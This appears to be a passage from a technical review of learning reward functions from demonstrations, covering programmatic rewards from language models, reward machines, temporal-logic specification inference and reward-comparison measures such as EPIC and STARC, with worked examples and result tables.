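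The proof also implies that small deductions at every step gradually cancel the milestone bonus, so in the long run the failed attempt is worth no more than doing nothing. If an episode ends before the bonus is fully cancelled, the attempt keeps some of its advantage, but the guarantee no longer holds exactly. The bonus can make learning faster or steadier, but experiments are needed to show whether it does. On two difficult simulated tasks, training was unstable with ordinary shaping and converged reliably with milestones.

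A reward can preserve the best policy and still guide learning poorly. If a peg jams in its hole, the robot has to pull it back and try another angle, but FLORA penalises pulling back because it reduces progress. The robot recovers the lost reward if it later succeeds, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty discourages it from trying the move.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

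Xu and colleagues tested FLORA on eight tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. After 100,000 training steps, policies trained with its rewards succeeded 96% of the time on four simple tasks. On four difficult tasks, after 200,000 steps, the success rate was 42%, nearly twice that of the best alternative.

They then trained a real Franka arm on three tasks. The main alternative was ReWiND, a neural reward model trained on a large collection of robot recordings and on the same demonstrations. The table gives successes out of 20 attempts.

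| Task | Training time | Success signal alone | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

FLORA's advantage on the first two tasks is speed, since ReWiND also reached 20 out of 20 after 40 minutes. On the bulb task, only FLORA succeeded, in 9 of 20 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 23% to 68%. The bulb policy started from 20 demonstrations, while the reward used only five.

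FLORA's same box-opening reward also worked, without being retrained, when the box was moved, the camera angle changed or a different box was used. Policies trained with it for 30 minutes succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts in each condition. Policies trained with ReWiND's reward succeeded in 10 attempts with the smallest change of position, 2 with the new camera angle and none in the other conditions.

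### Three different problems

GRACE and FLORA both return readable code, but GRACE infers the reward itself, including what counts as success, while FLORA is given a success signal and adds guidance to it. FLORA's program describes how the task usually progresses. It can't be evidence of what the expert wants because, by the shaping theorem, demonstrations fit every potential equally well. The success signal defines the goal, and in the real-robot experiments it came from a classifier. Someone who wanted to check the robot's goal would have to examine that classifier rather than FLORA's program.

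Eureka, an earlier and better-known method, is useful when someone can already measure success and wants a reward that trains an agent faster. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka gives a language model the simulator's source code and a description of the task. The model writes a reward, then improves it using a summary of how training went. Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka can't discover an unknown aim because, as *GRACE* points out, it needs the ground-truth reward to decide which candidate is best.

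| Method | What it receives | How it judges a program | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Expert trajectories, negatives, written instructions | Separation of expert states from negatives | A complete reward |
| FLORA | Five demonstrations, a task description, a success signal | Agreement with stage labels and steady progress | Guidance added to the success signal |
| Eureka | Simulator code, a task description, the true reward | True reward of a policy trained on the program | A complete reward |

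Newer methods extend Eureka's approach. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from a given measure of success, but its language model writes both the reward and the code that selects what the agent observes. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which uses a language model to derive both the reward and the measure of success from a written description, instead of being given a measure of success. It does not use demonstrations.

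### How much comes from the demonstrations?

If a language model can write a reward from a description alone, as in LEARN-Opt, a good program from GRACE may owe more to the model's prior knowledge than to the expert's demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues set out to recover rewards without an explicit task description, and they withheld the simulator's code. But each program receives the agent's instruction, and they prompt the language model to use it. An instruction such as "put the red ball in the right room" states most of the goal.

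The demonstrations clearly help. With eight negatives per task, accuracy on BabyAI rose from 0.59 with one expert trajectory to 1.00 with eight. If accuracy counts correctly ordered pairs of states, 0.59 is only slightly better than guessing. One early program assigned the number 3 to yellow. After the language model was given the program's mistakes, it reassigned 3 to purple and gave yellow the number 4. These numbers couldn't have come from the instruction, because they are specific to the game.

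This example suggests that the language model uses the demonstrations to work out how the game encodes its objects, and relies on its earlier training for the meaning of "go to the yellow ball". A direct test would give the model the instruction and the format of the states, but no demonstrations. *GRACE* doesn't report such a test, but it does introduce three new BabyAI tasks that the model couldn't have seen in public code. On two of these, PlaceBetween and SortColors, even policies trained with the ground-truth reward succeeded only 9% and 0% of the time, so the trained policies' results there are little evidence of how good GRACE's programs are.

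Prior knowledge is much less useful when the variables have no names. GRACE's printed reward for Hopper, the one-legged robot, refers only to numbered features. Most of its lines reward or penalise a feature according to whether the expert's values tend to be positive or negative. Nobody would write such a program from knowledge of how robots hop, so it must have come mostly from the data. Its comments can also be wrong, so a reader has to check the code. One comment describes a bonus for negative values of feature 0, but the code doubles the negative value and adds it to the reward, which makes it a penalty. Taking all the lines together, the program subtracts 2.5 for each unit that feature 0 is below zero and 2 for each unit above, so it penalises negative values more heavily than positive ones.

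FLORA relies on prior knowledge in a different place, taking its stages and structure from GPT-4.1. The stage labels were correct 84.7% of the time, and replacing them with human labels improved how well the rewards ranked attempts. With objects in new positions, the rank correlation with the simulator's own reward rose from 0.57 to 0.68. FLORA's five demonstrations all show successes, so its score does not directly test what a program does when the robot fails.

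But FLORA also needs informative demonstrations. When Xu and colleagues collected five demonstrations of a lever-pulling task that covered only an eighth of the range of positions, the rank correlation in new positions fell from 0.92 in their reference setting to 0.17. It fell to 0.13 when all five demonstrations were noisy, but barely changed when only three were noisy.

The data is most useful for tuning the constants. On peg insertion, the full method scored 8.95. Tuning the constants without letting GPT-4.1 revise its programs scored 8.74, while revision without tuning scored 7.69. The model's early drafts evidently had a reasonable structure, but their constants needed tuning.

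*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) divides the work this way. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are good at identifying what matters in a task but poorly equipped to decide how much each part matters. In their method, a model that reads images and text receives the simulator's code, a description and pictures of a demonstration, and writes a list of features as Python code. Maximum-entropy IRL then learns the weights. Afterwards, the model compares the expert's feature totals with the learner's and revises the features. ELEMENTAL's task success was 42.3% higher than that of earlier methods. The features come from the model and the weights from the demonstration, which makes it easier to see where each part of the reward came from.

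However, prior knowledge can't make up for missing inputs. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), another survey, warns that programs move much of the difficulty from predicting rewards to breaking down the task, designing features and getting reliable access to the state. If the available variables leave out something important, the code can do exactly what its author intended and still reward the wrong behaviour.

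It is also unclear how much the repeated rewriting adds. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that asking a language model for many independent solutions can often match an evolutionary search with far less generated text. Its tasks came from mathematics and system optimisation, so the result may not carry over to rewards. Feedback plainly helped GRACE correct its colour numbers, but Sapora's team didn't compare their search with 2,000 independent attempts.

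A language model's prior knowledge helps most when the expert wants what people usually want. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and the model will tend to choose the one that sounds most sensible. This works well for a bot that goes to the red ball because it was instructed to, but it would work less well for a taxi driver with a private reason to avoid certain streets, since the sensible explanation would omit that reason. GRACE's BabyAI experts all followed their instructions, so its results don't show whether a language model would detect an expert with a different goal.

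## Rewards that depend on the order of events

GRACE's programs score one state at a time, as do the weighted lists and formulas of the earlier sections. None of them can express a goal like the cart's parcel delivery, which depends on earlier events, unless the state records those events. A corridor with three squares shows why:

```
key | start | door
```

The agent must reach the key and then the door, and it fails if it touches the door first. The state includes only the agent's position. A competent expert goes left from the start square to get the key, comes back, and then goes right to the door. No reward based only on position makes this the only best behaviour. Without a deadline, the best action on a square is the same on every visit, so the expert's two choices at the start square can both be best only if left and right are equally good. In that case, walking straight to the door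 is as good as fetching the key first.

An engineer who knows the task could add "has the key" to the state. In IRL, though, nobody knows beforehand which past events matter, and recording all of them is impractical because an agent with four moves to choose from at each step has over a million possible histories after ten steps.

A *reward machine* is an automaton that stores only the relevant part of the past, in the form of its current stage. The corridor needs four stages:

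| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent reaches the key | Has key | 0 |
| No key | Agent reaches the door | Failed | 0 |
| Has key | Agent reaches the door | Done | 1 |

In every other case the stage stays the same and the reward is 0. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that the reward no longer depends on history once the state includes the machine's stage. The corridor has at most 12 combinations of square and stage, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the task.

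Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not", can express the same goal in one line:

once(door) and always(if door, then once(key))

Here "once" means at some point so far, and "always" means at every step so far. The formula is true of a trajectory if the agent has reached the door and had already visited the key every time it was at the door. User studies would be needed to tell whether people find such formulas easy to read.

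### Scoring a rule against chance

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) infer rules of this kind from an expert's demonstrations. They start with a list of candidate rules, each of which is true or false of a whole trajectory. For each rule, they compare the share of demonstrations that satisfy it with the share of trajectories that would satisfy it if the agent acted at random. If the expert always satisfies a rule that random actions rarely satisfy, the rule is a good guess at the expert's aim.

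The score comes from the maximum-entropy model. Suppose that a trajectory's return is some constant if it satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and that the constant makes the model satisfy the rule as often as the expert does. Each trajectory that satisfies the rule is then p/q times as probable as under random actions, and each trajectory that breaks it is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as probable. Taking logarithms and adding them up over N demonstrations gives:

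score = N × [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also assume that the expert does at least as well as chance, so they reject any rule with p below q. Without this assumption, every rule would have the same score as its opposite.

In the corridor, suppose that each recording has four moves, left or right, and that moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Of the 16 equally likely random sequences, 11 reach the door, but only 3 visit the key first. Five demonstrations all go left once and then right three times. The scores are:

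| Candidate rule | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reach the door | 1 | 11/16 | 1.87 |
| Reach the key, then the door | 1 | 3/16 | 8.37 |
| Go left, right, right, right | 1 | 1/16 | 13.86 |

Because p is 1, the third score is 5 × ln(16/3), or 8.37. The demonstrations therefore make this rule exp(8.37 − 1.87), or about 660, times as probable as "reach the door". The method also tolerates mistakes. If one of the five demonstrations went straight to the door, p would drop to 0.8 and the score to 4.40, still well above the 1.87 for "reach the door".

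The last row shows a problem, because the highest score goes to a rule that merely repeats the expert's moves. The strictest rule that the demonstrations satisfy always scores highest, so the method depends on a candidate list that leaves out rules like this one. A person has to write that list, or at least the grammar that generates it.

The preference for strict rules makes the search faster because it reduces how often the algorithm has to estimate q, which is the slow step. If two rules fit the same demonstrations and one is a stricter version of the other, the stricter one can't score lower, so the algorithm doesn't need q for the looser one. It works from strict rules to loose ones and estimates q only when a rule fits more demonstrations than its stricter neighbours.

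Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this on a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles. They programmed the robot to recharge and avoid lava, then gave it five demonstrations of an extra requirement, which was not to recharge while wet. A small grammar over the four tile colours produced 930 candidates. The search took about 95 seconds, computed q for 172 of them, and returned:

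always(if recharging and once(water), then no water since drying)

This is the missing requirement. It is joined to the existing rule with "and", so a trajectory must satisfy both to receive any reward. Adding two numerical rewards gives no such guarantee, because a large enough reward for one task can make up for breaking the other's rules. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues illustrate a related danger with a reward that ordinary maximum-entropy IRL learned for recharging and avoiding lava. It worked on the original grid, but after they removed one recharging tile, the path with the highest return crossed the lava.

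One small grid is weak evidence, and the researchers chose both the grammar and the colours. A yes-or-no rule also can't directly express goals that are a matter of degree, such as the cart's trade-off between speed and effort. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest that some of these goals can be replaced with yes-or-no ones. For example, an agent that has to win a race will run as fast as it can if every extra step brings a risk of losing.

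The original score doesn't account for the fact, discussed in the first section, that an agent can't choose how chance events turn out. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) uses the causal version of the model instead. It also represents all the possible futures compactly, which reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in the episode length.

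### Filling in an engineer's blanks

Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li of Boston University have an engineer write the structure of the reward and leave the numbers blank. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, the structure is a program. One of its test tasks is DoorKey, in which an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The program has five blanks, one for each kind of event:

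| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal | a |
| Unlock the door | b |
| Close the door | c, with a limit on the total penalty |
| Pick up the key | d |
| Drop the key | e, or 0 once the door is unlocked |

The program depends on history because it checks earlier events in the trajectory, for example whether the agent has unlocked the door. With poorly chosen values, such as d = 0.5 and e = −0.2, the agent could repeatedly pick up and drop the key, gaining 0.3 each time. The engineer therefore adds constraints, including that d + e ≤ 0 and that a is the largest value.

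*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) applies the same idea to automata. Its *symbolic reward machines* extend reward machines with blanks and with conditions that can count past events. Counting helps in KeyCorridor, where the agent has to search several rooms for a key. If every opened door earned an extra reward, the agent would be encouraged to keep opening doors, but without any door rewards it would have no guidance. The machine therefore subtracts the door rewards already given from the reward for finding the key. If the key's reward is 1 and each door's is 0.1, an agent that opens four doors gets 0.4 on the way and 0.6 for the key, and the total stays at 1 for any number of doors up to ten.

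The demonstrations then determine the numbers. The blanks can't simply go into AIRL's discriminator, because they appear inside conditions, where a small change may have no effect or a sudden one, so the algorithm can't compute a gradient. Zhou and Li use a neural reward as a go-between and repeat three steps:

1. The agent trains on the machine, with each blank set to its current best estimate.
2. The neural reward learns to tell the agent's trajectories from the expert's, with a penalty for straying too far from the machine's rewards.
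3. A second network proposes several sets of values for the blanks, and training shifts its proposals towards those that best match the neural reward and satisfy the constraints.

The third step measures the match by squared error. If the neural reward gives 0.3 for picking up the key, 0.6 for unlocking the door and 0.9 for reaching the goal, then values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 have an error of 0.03. Values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 have an error of 0.5, so training favours the first set. At the end, the neural reward is no longer needed.

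The earlier program method searches for values under which the discriminator would classify high-reward trajectories as expert demonstrations, without the matching step. To avoid training a policy for every set of values, it reuses the current agent's trajectories and weights each one by exp(total reward) divided by its probability under the current policy. If two equally probable trajectories have total rewards of 2 and 0, the first gets about 7.4 times the weight of the second.

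### What the demonstrations contribute

Both papers use the same three grid tasks, with ten demonstrations each. The third task, ObstructedMaze, has locked doors, keys hidden in boxes, and balls that block the way. Agents trained with symbolic reward machines learned all three tasks, while GAIL and GAN-GCL, another adversarial method with a neural reward, scored close to zero. With a single demonstration, agents using symbolic reward machines still averaged at least 0.8 out of 1 on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, and 0.7 on ObstructedMaze. The program method needed about six demonstrations for ObstructedMaze and did much worse with fewer.

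The learned values also worked on larger grids. A DoorKey machine with values learned on an 8-by-8 grid trained agents on a 16-by-16 grid, and one with values learned in a two-room ObstructedMaze worked in a nine-room version. Both sets of agents learned faster than with the default reward, which is given only for finishing the task.

The comparison with neural IRL is weak evidence of how well each method learns from demonstrations. GAIL had to learn from ten recordings that keys and doors matter, whereas the machine had that built in and only 5 to 12 numbers left to find, so it is unsurprising that one demonstration can be enough. A more informative baseline is the same machine with random numbers that satisfy the constraints, and this comparison shows that the demonstrations do help. In the larger DoorKey, agents trained on three such machines made some progress but did much worse than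 agents trained with the learned numbers. In a larger KeyCorridor, they didn't learn at all, while agents trained with the learned numbers did well.

The constraints also affect performance. Without any, the method solved DoorKey more slowly and failed on KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. Constraining only the signs, such as requiring a penalty to be zero or negative, was enough to restore good performance. On KeyCorridor, the agent learned faster with only sign constraints than with the full set, which suggests that the engineer's extra constraints had ruled out some good values.

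An engineer's structure can also prevent the method from learning what the expert wants. The DoorKey constraints require the value for closing the door to be zero or negative. If an expert closed every door to keep the heat in, the method could not learn to reward this from any number of demonstrations. The reward also can't include an event that the engineer left out. The taxi reward of Ziebart and colleagues has the same weakness.

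The structure takes skill to write, and engineers make mistakes. Zhou and Li limit the total penalty for closing the DoorKey door by applying it only while b + c × (number of closings) is positive. But their printed constraints also require b + c ≤ 0. Together, these rules penalise at most the first closing, or none if the count includes the current one, so one of the signs may be a misprint. For ObstructedMaze they designed three machines. The one that did best in the two-room maze did worst in the nine-room maze, possibly because it cancelled many earlier rewards whenever the agent unlocked a door. Zhou and Li's main goal for future work is to reduce this human effort. GRACE, which came later, uses a language model to write the structure.

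### Learning the automaton itself

Other methods learn the stages as well as the numbers. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) extends specification inference from a short list of rules to the much larger space of finite automata. The search alternates between a planner, which predicts how an expert with a given aim would behave, and an existing algorithm that learns automata from labelled examples. A person still has to supply the events, and the experiments used only a few.

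In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer the machine's stages from how the expert acts. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, the machine must be in a different stage after each. In the corridor, the expert leaves the start square to the left at first and to the right after visiting the key, so the machine needs at least two stages. Their algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find a machine that puts the two histories in each pair in different stages. It tries one stage, then two, and so on until the solver finds a solution. Ordinary IRL then finds the rewards.

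In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms in a fixed order. With histories of up to six events, there were 168,341 pairs to keep apart, or 7,264 after the researchers assumed that staying longer in a room makes no difference. The solver took less than a second on the smaller set. It found six machines, all identical to the true one except for the numbering of the stages. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of a certain length are always enough, but their bound for this task is 256 events, although six were enough in the test.

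Another test shows that the expert's behaviour does not always determine the machine's structure. A robot that stacked blocks in one arrangement and then another earned a reward of 1 per step forever after. If it passed through a forbidden arrangement, it got a single reward of 0.2 and then nothing. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer mattered, so the expert moved at random in both cases. More than 1,000 four-stage machines fitted this behaviour. The smallest machine that fitted had three stages, one fewer than the true machine, so choosing the simplest would have given the wrong structure, though it would still lead to the same behaviour in that environment.

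These results also require much more information than a set of demonstrations. The algorithm receives the expert's exact action probabilities after every history up to the chosen length, and the 2025 paper leaves finite sets of demonstrations to future work. With few demonstrations, the algorithm could treat a chance difference in the expert's actions after two histories as real and add a stage that the expert's aim doesn't have.

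The 2025 method still needs a person to specify which states count as which events. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement by having the solver choose the events and stages together. An active version collects longer trajectories only where they would help, which reduces the amount of data needed. The tests again use small grids, and the method still assumes known action probabilities. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) aims to handle messier inputs, such as images and sensor readings, and learns the automaton from raw experience without predefined events.

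But learning the events makes the result harder to read. An engineer's machine has an arrow labelled "unlock the door", while the 2026 solver returns an arrow labelled with a number, along with a list of the states the number stands for. The reader has to work out what those states have in common, and the solver's grouping may not match any concept a person would name.

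## Where symbolic rewards lose accuracy

Researchers measure the accuracy of a learned reward in at least three ways, and a reward can do well on one and badly on another. They can check whether it ranks the expert's states above other states, which is what GRACE's accuracy of 1.0 means. They can train a policy on it and score that policy with the ground-truth reward, as Baimukashev and colleagues did for the half-cheetah. Or they can measure the distance between the learned and ground-truth reward functions directly.

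The cart example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the motor's maximum effort is 12, and we have three-step recordings of the expert, who pushes with effort 7, and a slow learner, who pushes with effort 2.

| Reward | Pairs in which the expert's state ranks higher | True return of the best steady policy | EPIC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed − 0.1 × effort² (true reward) | 7 of 9 | 13.09 | 0 |
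| −abs(effort − 7) | 9 of 9 | 13.09 | 0.74 |
| speed | 9 of 9 | 6.19 | 0.28 |

The first measure compares each of the expert's three states with each of the learner's three. The true reward does worst on this measure because the expert starts from rest and earns only 2.1 on its first step, less than the learner earns on its second and third (2.6 and 3.1). The formula r = speed perfectly separates the expert's states from the learner's, but it trains a policy that pushes with full effort and earns less than half of the expert's return. The formula −abs(effort − 7) trains a perfect policy on this track, yet it is the furthest from the true reward.

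### How EPIC and STARC compare two rewards

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the sum of squared differences between two rewards' values is a poor measure of how similar the rewards are. Multiplying a reward by a thousand puts it far from the original by this measure, even though both rank all policies identically. The measure also puts a reward with tiny values close to its negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order.

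EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, avoids both problems. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced it as a way to compare rewards without training a policy. The first step removes any potential-based shaping. For each state, EPIC works out the average reward for leaving it with a random action and landing in a random next state. It then uses this average as a potential:

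standardised r = r + discount × average for next state − average for current state − constant

The constant is the discount times the average over all states. Every shaped version of a reward gives the same result, because the new potential cancels the old one. The three-state example from the second section shows this. (EPIC also needs rewards for impossible moves, so suppose that a jump from A straight to G originally pays 1 and that moves out of G pay 0.)

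| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | −0.23 |
| B to G | 1 | −4 | 0.47 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 | −0.23 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.23 |

The second step computes the correlation between the two standardised rewards over random states and actions, and turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Because it is based on correlation, it ignores scale and added constants. This makes it a *pseudometric*. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a pseudometric can be zero between two functions with different values, which makes it suitable for recognising equivalent rewards.

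EPIC's weakness is that it samples states and actions without regard to which transitions are possible. For the distances in the cart table, it samples every effort from 0 to 12 and every new speed from 0 to 24 with equal probability, in any combination, including full effort that leaves the cart stationary. Most of the variation in the true reward then comes from speed, so r = speed looks fairly accurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are unreliable. The paper's measure, DARD, draws next states from the environment's real dynamics when it removes shaping.

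STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, also uses the real dynamics. One version picks a reference policy and works out each state's expected return under it. It then replaces each reward with

standardised r = average of (r + discount × return from next state) − return from current state

The standardised reward is how much better or worse an action is than following the reference policy. In the three-state example, if the reference policy goes straight to G, the original and shaped rewards both become 0 for the two moves towards G, −0.19 for going back to A and −0.1 for staying at B. STARC next divides each standardised reward by its overall size, to remove the scale, and measures the distance between the results. A reward that gives 1 for staying at B and 0 for everything else is 1.71 from the original, out of a maximum of 2.

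The formula averages over an action's possible outcomes, so STARC also ignores changes that leave this average the same, such as swapping the rewards for the two outcomes of Gleave and Toyer's shortcut. EPIC doesn't ignore such changes. However, a STARC distance is valid for only one environment, so researchers have to recompute it if the environment's probabilities change.

Both measures bound *regret*, the true return that an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. EPIC distance gives an upper bound on the regret of optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues object that this leaves out policies that improve on the learned reward without reaching the optimum. They prove that STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret for these policies too. In their experiments, STARC distances also tracked worst-case regret more closely than EPIC or DARD distances. However, *Quantifying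 Differences in Reward Functions* found that EPIC distance predicted the returns of trained policies, even in new environments, so it is still useful despite its weaker guarantee.

All three distances require the ground-truth reward, which limits them to simulated tests. Even in simulation, Baimukashev and colleagues didn't compare reward functions directly, because they considered the comparison a poor guide to whether a policy completes the task. They instead measured true returns and how closely the learner's states matched the expert's. They found a correlation of 0.78 between learned and true returns, but only on the expert's own trajectories, so it can't reveal errors in states that the expert avoids.

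Skalse and colleagues note that true returns take a lot of compute to measure, and that a low return may result from problems in training the policy rather than from a bad reward. On GRACE's SortColors task, for example, policies trained with the ground-truth reward never succeeded.

### GRACE on four simulated robots

*GRACE* reports true returns for four robots, averaged over five random seeds. The policies in the first column trained with the ground-truth reward. The number after each neural method is how many expert trajectories it received, and the ± figures are standard deviations.

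| Robot | Ground truth | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 ± 54 | 2,143 ± 80 | 2,106 ± 76 | 1,902 ± 183 | 2,056 ± 92 | 2,028 ± 82 |
| Walker | 2,675 ± 292 | 2,072 ± 576 | 2,229 ± 600 | 790 ± 90 | 1,982 ± 101 | 2,108 ± 293 |
| Ant | 6,239 ± 237 | 5,707 ± 210 | 6,085 ± 804 | 3,871 ± 408 | 5,521 ± 674 | 4,308 ± 306 |
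| Humanoid | 6,455 ± 302 | 5,809 ± 106 | 5,921 ± 301 | 4,772 ± 251 | 6,521 ± 337 | 6,512 ± 291 |

On Hopper, GRACE did slightly better than both neural methods. On Ant, it clearly beat AIRL, but its lead over GAIL with 200 trajectories is within the noise. On Walker, GRACE's results vary so much between seeds that the best method is unclear from the table. With GPT-4o, GRACE averaged slightly less than AIRL on Walker.

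Humanoid is the exception, with GRACE's returns 9% to 11% below GAIL's, a gap several times larger than variation between seeds would explain. GAIL and AIRL matched the ground-truth policy. On every robot, GRACE still beat GAIL when GAIL was trained on 10 trajectories, but the table doesn't list how many GRACE used, so we can't tell from it which method needs less data.

Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model has trouble reasoning about long arrays of numbers. On these robots, GRACE describes each variable with statistics such as its mean, its percentiles and how much it differs between the expert and the negatives. That works for a few dozen variables, but Humanoid has far more. The explanation is plausible, and two different language models showed the same drop. But the researchers didn't test it, for example by giving the model only the most informative variables. Both models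 are also old now, so newer ones may do better.

The GRACE paper describes high-dimensional input as a key limitation of using programs as rewards. A program can't easily recognise a cat in an image, so it can't easily reward a robot for walking up to one. Programs can also be brittle, because a small change to the environment may violate an assumption in the code and make the reward fail completely, while a neural network often gets worse gradually. And it isn't clear that GRACE could use millions of demonstrations, as neural methods can.

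GRACE failed differently on OpenMatchingDoor, one of the new BabyAI tasks, in which the agent finds a key in a room with several doors and has to open the door of the same colour. GRACE's accuracy was 1.0, as on every BabyAI task, but policies trained on its reward succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the ground-truth reward and 20% for GAIL.

These numbers could mean that the program rewards the right thing but gives too little guidance before the agent reaches the goal, or that it rewards opening any door. An untrained agent rarely opens a door, so the second kind of program would still rank the expert's final states above almost all of the negatives. Sapora and colleagues report a similar mistake on OpenTwoDoors, where GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order of the doors. The expert data contains little evidence of that order because it consists only of final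 states, in which both doors are already open.

### Replacing the program with a network

GRACE's comparison with neural methods changes many things at once, including the search, the data and the training. In a cleaner test, Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's program with a transformer, a type of neural network, and kept the motion tracks, five demonstrations and training objective the same.

They scored both versions in two ways. *Progress alignment* is the rank correlation between predicted progress and time in new successful attempts. *Ranking* is the rank correlation between the model's ordering of 30 attempts per task and the ordering by the simulator's reward. The 30 attempts consist of ten successes, ten partial successes and ten random attempts.

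| | Progress alignment | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Program, usual positions | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Transformer, usual positions | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Program, objects moved by 40 cm | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Transformer, objects moved by 40 cm | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The transformer tracked progress better in both conditions but ranked attempts worse. This makes sense because all five demonstrations were successes and the objective rewards a number that rises over time. A network can satisfy that objective by tracking elapsed time, which doesn't help it identify a failed attempt. A program that measures the distance between the gripper and the lid will give a low value if the gripper never reaches the lid.

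Xu and colleagues tested one network on one set of tasks, which is too little to support their claim that the result "proves" an unconstrained network can't learn the boundaries of failure from successes alone. A different architecture or more regularisation might have done better. The program also had an advantage besides its symbolic form, because GPT-4.1 wrote it with some prior knowledge of how people open boxes. A fairer test of the form would have GPT-4.1 choose the measurements and a small network combine them.

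Xu and colleagues also claim that the program's geometric constraints remain valid when conditions change. But moving the objects cut the program's lead in ranking score from 0.20 to 0.05. Removing the step that expresses positions relative to the objects had a larger effect, lowering the score in new positions from 0.57 to 0.47. The paper describes replacing the three-dimensional tracker with a two-dimensional one as harmful, and this did reduce progress alignment, but it raised the ranking score slightly, to 0.59. The experiment is good evidence that a program helps to detect failures in familiar conditions, but weak evidence that it generalises better to new positions.

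### Why results from different papers can't be pooled

Averaging the gap in returns between symbolic and neural rewards across every paper doesn't work, as the results for the ant show.

| | Baimukashev and colleagues | *GRACE* |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | MuJoCo (Gymnasium's Ant-v4) | Brax |
| Expert trajectories for the neural methods | 150 | 200 |
| Policy trained on the ground truth | 1,970 | 6,239 |
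| AIRL | −1,189 | 4,308 |
| GAIL | −389 | 5,521 |
| Symbolic reward | 2,236 | 5,707 and 6,085 |

Comparing the symbolic result from the first paper with the AIRL result from the second would make the network look almost twice as good. The opposite pairing would show a very large advantage for symbolic rewards. Dividing each score by the ground-truth policy's score puts the papers on a common scale, but AIRL then gets −60% in one and 69% in the other.

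A negative score on the ant suggests that training went badly wrong, because an ant that did nothing should score about zero or better. Baimukashev and colleagues attribute the weak neural results to a lack of data, but that is unlikely to fully explain a score of −389 with 150 trajectories. In *GRACE*, GAIL reached 3,871, or 62% of the ground-truth policy's score, with only ten trajectories. The simulator, the tuning and the small reward network could all have contributed.

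Comparisons within one paper are safer because the methods share a simulator and an expert, but they still depend on how much effort the researchers put into the baselines. Researchers introducing a symbolic method have little incentive to tune the neural baselines, and a lead over a baseline that does worse than standing still is not informative. Comparing with the ground-truth policy avoids this problem. The selected features in Baimukashev and colleagues' tests fell 19% to 27% short of that policy on every robot except the ant, and GRACE with GPT-4o fell 3% to 23% short on its four robots.

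### Trees against networks

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) provide a comparison from outside IRL in *Reward Learning with Trees*. They learned decision-tree rewards from people's preferences between trajectories instead of from demonstrations, and tested the method on three tasks in which one aircraft has to manoeuvre relative to another.

Their method first estimates a return for each trajectory, so that the preferred trajectories tend to get higher numbers. It then grows a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the speed is above 5. It gives each step a value equal to its trajectory's estimated return divided by the trajectory's length, and the reward at each leaf is an average of these values over the steps that reach it.

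Suppose two ten-step cart trajectories have estimated returns of 20 and 0. Each step of the better trajectory counts as 2, and each step of the worse one as 0. If the leaf for speeds above 5 contains eight steps from the better trajectory and two from the worse one, its reward is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The other leaf's reward is 0.4. The tree's total is then 8 × 1.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 13.6 for the better trajectory and 6.4 for the worse one, so the tree predicts the preference correctly.

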